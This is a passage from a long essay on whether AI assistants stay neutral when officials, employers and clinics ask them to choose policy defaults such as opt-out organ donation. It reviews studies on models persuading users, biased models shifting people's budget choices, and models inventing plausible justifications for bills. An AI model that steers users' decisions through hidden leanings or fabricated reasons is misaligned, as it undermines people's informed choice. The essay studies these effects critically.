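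Another problem with the objection is that if every answer were equally political, an assistant that calls opponents of opt-out selfish would be no worse than one that explains their reasons, and hardly anyone believes that. Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, wrote that neutrality comes in degrees, and Fisher and colleagues build on this idea with eight ways of approximating it. These include refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, stating a bias openly, and offering assistants with different leanings. They tested these methods on nine models with 7,314 political queries and found trade-offs between usefulness, safety, fairness and the user's freedom to decide. Refusal, for instance, avoids an explicit recommendation but doesn't help the official.

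An auditor could compare how neutral assistants are about defaults by checking whether their advice follows the user's stated values. Suppose one official says that consent is a right, another says that saving patients comes first, and a third states no priority. One assistant recommends opt-in to all three. Another recommends opt-out to the second official and opt-in to the other two. Neither is fully neutral, because both favour opt-in when the user has stated no values, but the second assistant imposes its ranking on fewer people.

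An auditor could also check whether an assistant applies the same standard of evidence to both sides. An assistant that dismissed the rise in deceased donors as unproven but presented the equally uncertain fall in living donors as established would favour opt-in, even if it never recommended a law.

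## How far an assistant's leaning spreads

An assistant that always recommends opt-in could influence far more people than a human adviser with the same leaning, because millions of people use the same few products. Whether it does depends on how many people who choose defaults ask an assistant, how similar the answers are, and how often an answer changes the decision.

Suppose 1,000 employers are choosing a rule for their pension plans. Then:

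Net shift to opt-in = employers × share who ask × share of askers whose decision the advice changes × (share advised opt-in − share advised opt-out)

If 400 employers ask an assistant which default to use, and one answer in ten changes the employer's decision, the answers change 40 decisions. If 70% of the answers recommend opt-in and the rest recommend opt-out, 28 employers switch to opt-in and 12 to opt-out, a net shift of 16 toward opt-in. If every answer recommended opt-in, the net shift would be 40. If the answers were evenly split, 20 employers would switch each way and the net shift would be zero.

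This calculation works better for employers, clinics and website owners than for parliaments. Germany has one donor law, so an assistant's single answer to the right official could affect 84 million people, or no one if the Bundestag doesn't follow that official's advice.

### Who asks

Many people who work on legislation now use assistants. Pluribus News (2025) reports that the share of US state legislative staff who said they used AI tools in legislative work rose from 20% to 44% in a year. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, describes a national assembly where 41% of administrative staff were using AI tools in 2025. Sobieski (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that a US Senate memo allows aides to use ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for research, drafting and briefings.

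The broadest survey, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), covered 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. It found that 68% had used generative AI such as ChatGPT at work. In the United Kingdom the figure was 55%, up from 22% in 2023. Among people working in legislation and governance, the share who had used some form of AI was 51% in the United Kingdom, 57% in the seven EU countries, 68% in the United States and 96% in South Africa. These last figures are rough, because only about 50 of the EU respondents worked in that field and the researchers recruited everyone through a paid-survey website, whose members may use more technology than their colleagues.

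Over 70% of the generative AI users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to edit documents or to write and review reports. Many officials therefore use an assistant when they write about policy, but the survey doesn't show how many ask it which policy to choose. Their employers may not know either, since 65% of respondents in the EU countries had used generative AI, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

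Parliamentary documents show the same growth in AI drafting. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written paragraphs and ran it on written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the program flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4% of the British texts, all presumably false alarms. That share was 15.5% in the first four months of 2026. The Swedish figure rose from 1.0% in the 2021–22 session to 9.4% in 2025–26. A keyword search found no text that disclosed using AI. The results can't show whether a politician asked for arguments for a policy already chosen or let the assistant choose the policy.

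Lawmakers may vote on a bill without knowing that a chatbot drafted it. In June 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to draft a law that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. Unbias the News reports that the council passed the bill unanimously, and that the councillor revealed the chatbot's role only after the bill had become law. The councillor seems to have picked the aim, but ChatGPT would have filled in anything the request left open, such as whether residents had to apply for the exemption.

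Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, also tested whether assistants would be good at this work. They gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Another model then scored the answers against the real justifications from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored about 4.6, and three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on bills that put EU directives into national law and worst on bills with local political motives, such as one reserving money for a religious institution, where they invented plausible reasons.

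The Romanian study suggests that an assistant could write a fluent argument for an opt-out donor law, which many countries have already debated, but might leave out the reasons that matter in the country concerned. The study doesn't show that legislators use assistants, and its models were justifying bills that somebody else had proposed.

There is much less evidence about companies. The surveys cover public employees, and nobody seems to have counted how many employers ask an assistant which pension default to adopt, although employers make far more of these decisions than parliaments do.

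### Whether one assistant gives everyone the same answer

An assistant's leaning could spread widely even if companies' models disagreed, because many people use the same one. Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed generative AI users, and at least half named ChatGPT as a tool they used. If ChatGPT gave all of them the same advice, its competitors' recommendations would matter little.

ChatGPT doesn't give everyone the same answer, since it can draw on a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports early results from a Princeton team that measured the effect of this memory just before the November 2026 US elections. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The same political questions were put to ChatGPT four times from each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with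 it off. Two other models, which weren't told which answers had used memory, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. A shift that small would barely change a leaning that all users' answers shared. If ChatGPT's answers favoured opt-in by half a point on a similar scale, users who preferred opt-out would still get answers favouring opt-in by more than 0.4 points.

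Some answers changed much more than the average. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote Democratic with memory on. But the judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. ChatGPT may be more willing to recommend a donor law than a candidate, so personalisation could have a larger effect on answers about donor laws. However, its memory is less likely to contain a user's views on consent than hints about their party. Answers probably change more when users state their view in the question, as Chalkidis found with other political topics.

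### How alike different models are

The best-known evidence that models resemble one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical lists. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

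That comparison exaggerates the likeness, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A speech for opt-out and a speech against it would both refer often to donors, families and consent. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as for the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

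The answers were still somewhat similar after this correction. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They point out that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so people might be just as repetitive.

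Two other studies did compare models with people, and their results differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players chose among options with no reward for agreeing or disagreeing, and the models' choices were much more alike than people's. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models chose between values in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the correlation between any two models was at least 0.99. But the correlation between the models and 47 people was also 0.99. That comparison used average results for each value, which could hide a lot of disagreement about particular dilemmas. Still, it suggests that models can agree because they have all picked up common human priorities. If so, their shared advice wouldn't move public decisions far from what people would have chosen anyway.

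Questions about policy produce more disagreement. *MillStone* (2025) measured the positions of nine models on contested issues, such as whether the US should keep the penny. The models were nearly unanimous on 26 issues (24%) but disagreed on many others. Seven models overwhelmingly supported withdrawing the penny, while Llama 3.1 8B always supported keeping it. All the models that answered the full set took the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, so some of their agreement may come from how the issues were worded.

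Two models can disagree even on a small policy choice. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) had models vote on 27 packages of transport policy. In one scenario, GPT-4o's votes always chose the same package, which kept the sales tax at its existing 1%. When Claude 3.5 voted instead, that package won only 40% of the time, and a package that halved the tax sometimes won. Both models are old, and the study covers a single field. Still, together with the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found over conflicting values, it suggests that models are unlikely to all recommend the same defaults unless the training of most models happens to favour the same side.

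Models may be more alike in the details that users don't mention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined code from Kaggle, a data science competition site, and found that AI use can standardise technical conventions while people's problem-solving strategies stay varied. It attributes this to users specifying some things and leaving others to the model. If the same division applies to registration forms, the data-sharing boxes could become uniform across thousands of clinics, even while assistants gave varied answers to direct questions about health data. Patients who disliked the usual default would then struggle to find a clinic with a different one. Nobody has tested this for consent forms.

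### Whether advice changes decisions

Experiments leave little doubt that a model can change people's political opinions when it is used to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models argued for a position on British politics. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than a written message from the same model, which implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

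Models also differ in how well they persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Two assistants with the same leaning could therefore influence users' views to different degrees.

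An assistant that favors certain policy defaults would rarely promote them directly, but it might influence people through the moral outlook behind its answers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, published in April 2026, tested whether models can change people's views on policies by discussing only moral dilemmas with them.

The researchers gave one version of GPT-4o a rule-based morality, which forbids certain acts whatever the benefit, and another an outcome-based morality, which aims for the greatest overall wellbeing. In the first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions. Their moral inclinations moved towards the morality given to the version they used. The two groups differed by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations just after the discussions, and by 0.5 to 0.7 two weeks later.

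These participants each had about 49 exchanges with a model that consistently argued from one moral theory, and few users would get that much exposure in ordinary use. The lasting effect may also be partly due to memory, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the model.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, measured the effect on policy views. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 new policies that their local government might introduce, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. A control group did the dilemmas without a model. The rule-based model made people more rule-minded, which lowered their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. For compulsory organ donation, it lowered agreement by an estimated 0.43 points and voting intention by 0.36.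 The outcome-based model made people more outcome-minded, but this had no significant effect on their view of any policy.

These estimates cover only the part of the effect that passed through people's moral inclinations, so they aren't simple differences in support between the groups. Because every policy was new, the rule-based model may have turned people either against compulsion or against change of any kind, which is the explanation the researchers favour. Mirrored questions about repealing existing policies would separate these explanations. The result for compulsory donation may also not apply to opt-out donation.

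None of these experiments closely matches the case of an official who asks once for advice on a donor law. The moral discussions resemble months of conversation with an assistant that has a strong philosophy. The conversations about British politics are closer to the official's case, since each dealt directly with a political question. But their effect of about 10 points is probably larger than the effect on the official would be, because those conversations were meant to persuade people and an assistant's advice usually isn't.

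In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people proposed how to divide a government budget, consulted a model, and could then change their proposal. Those who consulted a politically biased model moved their budgets towards its bias more than those who consulted a neutral one, even when the bias conflicted with their own politics. Forty-eight percent of participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget. People who noticed the bias were influenced as much as people who didn't, although those who knew more about AI seemed to be influenced less.

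The participants were members of the public, and their budgets had no consequences. A real official has to satisfy colleagues, legal advisers and a minister, any of whom can reject the advice. Evidence from the US Congress suggests that such checks matter, or that politicians mainly use AI to express views they already hold. *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker's analysis of congressional speeches and bills, found that AI use was widespread but that the bills members proposed were no different. However, speeches written with AI were substantially more socially progressive, even after accounting for the member's politics. This is one author's analysis, and members who let AI write their speeches may differ from the rest in ways it missed.

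A default in a draft like the clinic manager's form can take effect without persuading anyone, so persuasion experiments can't measure its influence. A suitable experiment would give managers draft forms with the box ticked or unticked and count how often they changed it.

### When assistants accept other people's defaults

An assistant that fills in forms for its users could also spread defaults, but they would be the form writers' defaults rather than its own. How far they spread depends on how often the assistant leaves them unchanged.

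*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* found that most of the eight models it tested followed defaults much more than people did. The task was a game with baskets of hidden prizes, in which players could spend two points to look at part of a basket's contents before choosing one. In half of the games, the program first offered the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, as a default. Without the default, people earned about 161 points on average, GPT-4o Mini 143 and Claude 3 Haiku 148. With it, people earned 175, while GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and o3-mini all earned 179.54. The identical scores suggest that these four models took the default almost every time.

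Taking the default was a good strategy in this game because the researchers had marked a good basket. A company that ticks a box on its own sign-up page has no such reason to help the user. The models were still sensitive to nudges when they were asked to reason step by step or shown how people had played. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to steer.

The more recent experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, with seven models and two games about shared resources, shows how much depends on the sentence beside the default. They presented each pre-filled number in four ways and measured how much likelier the model became to choose it, where 0 means no effect:

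| How the prompt presented the number | Taking from a common pool | Contributing to a common fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Individual models varied more across wordings than these averages do. When the number for the common pool was 18, Llama 3.3 chose it with a probability of 0.99 under the first wording and 0.00 under the third. GPT-5.4's probability of choosing 26, a number with no strategic merit, was 0.27 under the first wording and 0.88 under the second.

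Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording mattered more than the model. Their results for the common pool support this better than those for the common fund, where GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B almost ignored the default however the prompt presented it. In both games, results for the same wording varied more across models and numbers than the average result varied between wordings. It is safer to conclude that nobody can predict from a model's name alone how an assistant will treat a default.

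The default also influenced the models less when they chose from three numbers instead of 31. A consent box offers only two options, so its default could influence them even less, though that extrapolates from games to forms. The researchers couldn't include Claude or Gemini.

Records of earlier decisions can also act like defaults. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models made approval decisions under nine public policies after looking up past cases. The recorded outcomes of those cases shifted the models' decisions in the same direction, by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for Luna. An agency that used such a system could keep repeating its old decisions, including any bad ones.

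Defaults can spread this way even if the assistant has no leaning. If most companies pre-tick the box for sharing data, assistants that accept it will increase sharing, even if they would recommend opt-in to a ministry. The company sets the default and writes the sentence beside it, so it could also learn which wording makes assistants comply. A user could prevent this by telling the assistant in advance never to share data. If many users did so, assistants would make defaults less influential, because one instruction would replace hundreds of boxes that people now leave as they are.

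### Which condition has the most support

The evidence is strongest for the claim that many people ask AI assistants for help. Surveys and parliamentary texts from several countries all show wide and growing use, but they mostly record requests for drafts, which are a weaker form of asking than requests for recommendations. Experiments also provide good evidence that a model's slant can change people's choices, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

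The assumption that assistants are alike has the weakest support. Models often disagree about policy, the best-known measure of their similarity partly reflects a shared topic, and no study has compared their advice on defaults. It is therefore more plausible that a leaning spreads through a single dominant product, or through the unmentioned boxes in forms, than through assistants in general.

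## What an assistant should say when asked to choose a default

When the German official asks whether to support the opt-out bill, an assistant can decline to recommend anything, set out both sides, apply the values the official has stated, or recommend one rule and name the value behind the recommendation. There is a reasonable case for each approach, but each fails in some situations.

### Four ways of answering

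The democratic case for declining is that the official answers to voters through a minister, while voters can't remove an assistant. But a bare refusal also withholds help that isn't political, such as figures on how many donors other countries gained by switching. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats bare refusals as failures (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock. The approved answer gives no direct advice on the stock, but explains that index funds suit most people better and offers to make the case for and against buying. An answer that mainly points out that the model isn't a licensed adviser counts as a violation.

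Setting out both sides informs the official and leaves the decision to them. This approach suits questions on which the evidence is thin and both sides have a serious moral case. Its main failure is false balance. An employer might read that automatic enrolment "may raise participation" and "may reduce employees' sense of control" without learning that the effect on participation is large and well measured, while the effect on felt control is uncertain. The assistant also chooses which points to list, so an answer that looks balanced can still favour one side.

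An assistant imposes its own ranking of values least when it follows the values the asker has stated. If a minister has ruled out taking organs without explicit permission, the most useful answer explains how to get more donors under opt-in. But the person asking is usually not the one who will live with the default. If a data broker says it wants as many records as possible, following that value means recommending a pre-ticked consent box. Many officials state no values, or say they want to respect consent and save lives, which doesn't settle which default to recommend.

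When an assistant names the value that decided its recommendation, the official can act on the advice or dispute the value. But the official may remember the recommendation and forget that it depends on that value. In the experiment on government budgets, a biased model influenced people who noticed its bias as much as people who didn't, so openness may protect users less than one would hope. The stated value may also not be what produced the advice. An assistant could cite consent while favouring whichever law exists, and only mirrored questions would reveal this.

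### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what constituents say they want, or a trustee, who does what he or she judges to be best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. An assistant acts as a delegate if it follows people's stated values, and as a trustee if it recommends what it judges would serve them best.

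Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested how much the role changes a model's decisions. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models voted on policy proposals on behalf of each one. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In the simpler of two versions, with *w* as the weight on the short term:

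Value of a vote = *w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

The trustee votes for whichever answer has the higher value. Suppose a model scores a "yes" to opt-out at 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" at 55 and 60. The trustee votes "yes" if *w*, the weight on the short term, is below 0.4 and "no" if it is above. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of *w* and on four scores that nobody can check.

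The researchers also asked each model for its own position on every proposal, without a biography. Some proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage. On these, trustees that put most weight on the long term voted for the model's own position more often than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's position | Trustee votes matching the model's position |
|---|---|---|
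| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration, which the models favoured, rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was greatest among the imaginary voters who disagreed most with the models. Agreement with the models' position on contested proposals rose from 19% to 62% among Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats.

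Other proposals concerned matters on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Here trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, because its scores on some issues changed with the phrasing.

This supports trustees on factual questions less strongly than it seems to, because every model already agreed with the experts on every one of these proposals. Acting as a trustee may make a model follow the evidence, or it may only make the model vote for its own view. To tell these apart, researchers would need issues on which experts agree with one another but the model disagrees with them.

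The voters were imaginary too, so Fulay and colleagues could not check whether the delegates predicted real people's votes or whether the trustees served those people's interests. Newer models have replaced all four that they tested. A trustee that departs from a voter's opinion isn't necessarily wrong, since people sometimes oppose policies that would benefit them.

The result is still a good reason not to let an assistant act as a trustee on a whole question about defaults, because a single recommendation would mix its estimate of the extra donors with its view of consent, and the official could not separate them. The assistant would do better to use its own judgement on the facts and follow the official on the values. It should correct an official who thinks that 99% of people donate under opt-out, even if this is unwelcome, but not one who thinks that consent matters more than a hundred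 extra donors.

### When nobody has chosen the standard

Following people's values is harder when they want different things. A ministry that sets a default for patients has to combine the preferences of those who want to be in with the preferences of those who want to be out, and the preferences themselves don't determine how. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, by Du (2026), examines who makes that choice when a model gives the advice. In each test, two people had rated five options and the model had to help them pick one. One set of ratings was:

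| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but the user rates it 1. Option D totals 8, but nobody rates it below 4. Adding up the ratings is like judging a default by total welfare, while choosing the option whose lowest rating is highest is like protecting the people a default would hurt most.

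Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 1,200 cases in which these two rules led to different options. Half the cases used invented ratings and half used real film ratings. When the request left open who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user told them to ask first and not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they recommended a single option in only one of 3,600 answers. Nearly all the other answers explained which option each rule led to and asked the user to choose between the rules. When the user left the choice of rule to the model, all three always recommended an option.

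As expected, the models asked which standard to use when the user told them to, but they seldom asked otherwise. That matters because an official who simply wants to know which default is better hasn't said what standard to judge by. When both people had the same favourite, models told to ask first still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases.

When the models chose the rule themselves, they reached different results. With the ratings above, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Across the invented ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total 79% of the time, Qwen 81% and Claude 53%. The models could apply either rule without error when told which to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. In a separate check, repeating an identical request changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. If policy advice varies in the same way,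 an official who asked again could get a different recommendation on donor law. Nobody has tested this, and advising on policy is very different from working with two people's film ratings.

Models also fill gaps in what one person has told them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) asked four models which of two sets of items a person would prefer when the person's ranking of single items didn't settle it. The models almost always chose the set containing the top-ranked item, even when that set had one item and the other had 20, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but on one of them it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that answer for questions the rankings did settle. In policy advice, instructions to defer could similarly make an assistant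 vague about facts that aren't in dispute.

An official can avoid much of this by asking the assistant to show which default follows from each standard, without choosing a standard itself. A developer could build the same request into its product.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

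Respect for people's agency is a reason to inform them and make leaving easy, but it doesn't favour either opt-in or opt-out. Under opt-in, nobody joins without acting, but opt-out helps a worker who wants to save and never gets round to the form. Required choice is the most literal way to have people choose, though it doesn't help them understand the options. An opt-out scheme that everyone has heard of and can leave in a minute may do more for agency than an opt-in register that few people know exists.

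The Spec's rules for the model's own behaviour could still make it lean towards opt-in defaults. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may help users reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". Thaler makes almost the same complaint about governments that presume consent. The October 2025 version also told models not to share private data, or change sharing settings, without explicit authorisation, which is an opt-in rule for the assistant's own actions. A model that learned these rules well might apply them to donor laws and patient databases, where OpenAI may never have meant them to apply. This is conjecture, but an auditor could test it by comparing models trained with and without these passages.

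On contested questions, the new Spec supports following the values a user states and rules out guessing them. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. If an official says that consent comes first, the model should therefore give advice on that basis, but it should not describe opt-out more favourably because an official's earlier chats suggest a career in transplant surgery. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective.

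These principles leave a lot to the model's judgement, as OpenAI intends. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to act well where their instructions run out. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Whether to presume consent is a hard case. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so it is poor evidence of what ChatGPT will tell an official.

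Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Notes on the document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, list honesty "free of epistemic cowardice" among its principles and quote Anthropic as treating excessive caution as a risk as real as harm. Both points count against refusing the official's question or answering it vaguely, but neither favours opt-in or opt-out. Anthropic adds that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, so these principles may not describe a ministry's custom product.

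### A weak answer and a better one

Suppose the official asks, "Should Germany adopt opt-out organ donation?" and says nothing about the government's priorities. A weak answer might read:

> Organ donation is a sensitive topic with good arguments on both sides. Opt-out can save lives, but individual autonomy and informed consent matter too. A balanced approach would be to keep the current system and invest in public awareness, but the right choice depends on Germany's values.

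This advice sounds neutral but recommends opt-in as the balanced choice. The official can't tell from it whether opt-out would add ten donors a year or a thousand. In a country with opt-out, the same advice to "keep the current system" would favor opt-out. The last sentence mentions values but doesn't explain which ones support which law.

A better answer is longer:

> Opt-out would greatly increase the number of people the law counts as donors, but it would do much less for transplants. In six countries that switched, deceased donors rose by 7% on average, though the true effect could be zero. The same change in Germany would mean about 100 more donors a year, with a plausible range from 60 fewer to 260 more. Some researchers also find that living donors become rarer, which others dispute. The choice depends on whether you think the state may treat silence as permission to take organs. If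 you think it never may, I'd recommend keeping opt-in whatever the numbers. If you think it may when people know the rule and can easily object, I'd recommend supporting the bill, provided that an uncertain gain of about 100 donors is worth the change to you. If you want a single recommendation, I'd need to know which view the government takes. Under either law, I'd recommend paying for trained staff to identify possible donors and speak with families. I'd also suggest checking whether the bill gives relatives a veto, which would lower the expected gain, because families in England and the Netherlands have refused in more than half of the cases where the dead person had left no decision. The case for the bill would be weaker if a survey showed that most unregistered people wouldn't know about the new rule. It would be stronger with firm evidence of 200 extra donors a year, except for someone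 who rejects silence as consent.

The official can use this answer before settling the moral question, because the advice about staff holds under both opt-in and opt-out laws. The answer would also work if Germany already had opt-out. The assistant would only need to reverse the proposed change and mention the cost of making it.

This description isn't perfectly neutral, because it puts permission at the centre, as opponents of the bill do. A patients' group might say the question is whether the state may let people die for lack of organs that most of the dead would gladly have given. An assistant could give each description in one sentence, but it would still have to put one first. An auditor could check whether it always starts with the same one.

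### The same approach for pensions and health records

An employer who asks which rule to use for a new pension plan should get a more direct answer:

> I recommend enrolling staff automatically and letting them opt out at any time. At one large American company, this raised participation from 49% to 86%. The effect on savings is likely to be smaller. At four American companies, it was about 0.6% of pay after subtracting money that people withdrew or lost by leaving early. This advice assumes that most of your staff will later be glad they saved. If many have expensive debts, or if their needs differ widely and they tend to put off decisions, I recommend making everyone choose instead. Before you decide, it's worth checking whether the law already requires automatic enrolment, as it does in the United Kingdom.

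A recommendation is reasonable here because few employers or workers would reject the value behind it, and workers who dislike the plan can opt out. The evidence on participation is also much firmer than the evidence on donors. But an employer who wanted to spend as little as possible on contributions might prefer opt-in, and an assistant that simply followed that wish would help the company at its workers' expense. In its answer, the assistant therefore says that it is judging the plan by what staff would want. If the employer asks how to keep contributions low, the assistant can answer and explain who would lose.

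A health ministry planning a research database needs to settle some facts before any recommendation is worth much:

> You first need to decide who may use the records, how you will protect them, and whether you will delete researchers' copies when a patient withdraws. If protection is weak or withdrawal doesn't work, I recommend opt-in. If both are sound, opt-out would give you far more complete data. In the one study that compared the rules directly, 96% of patients took part under opt-out and 21% under opt-in, though those figures don't show that patients benefit from the research. The choice then depends on how much risk you would accept for a few patients with illnesses they need to hide, in exchange for research that may help everyone. If you would accept some risk, I recommend opt-out with a plain letter and a simple way to leave. If you would accept very little, I recommend asking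 every patient, or leaving out sensitive diagnoses unless the patient agrees. Researchers would then learn less about those illnesses. A lawyer should confirm the legal basis, because silence does not count as consent under European data protection law.

Unlike with the donor law, the ministry controls much of this. Better security or a working right to delete could change the advice even if nobody's view of consent changed. So the assistant does more good by asking about the design than by assuming one and choosing a default for it.

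The clinic manager who wants a registration form hasn't asked for advice, and the assistant can't present both sides of the question in a tick box. OpenAI's new Spec expands the guidance on telling users about side effects, and setting a default nobody asked for could reasonably count as one. One sentence beside the draft would be enough: "This form shares records with researchers only if the patient ticks the box, so please check that this is the rule you want."
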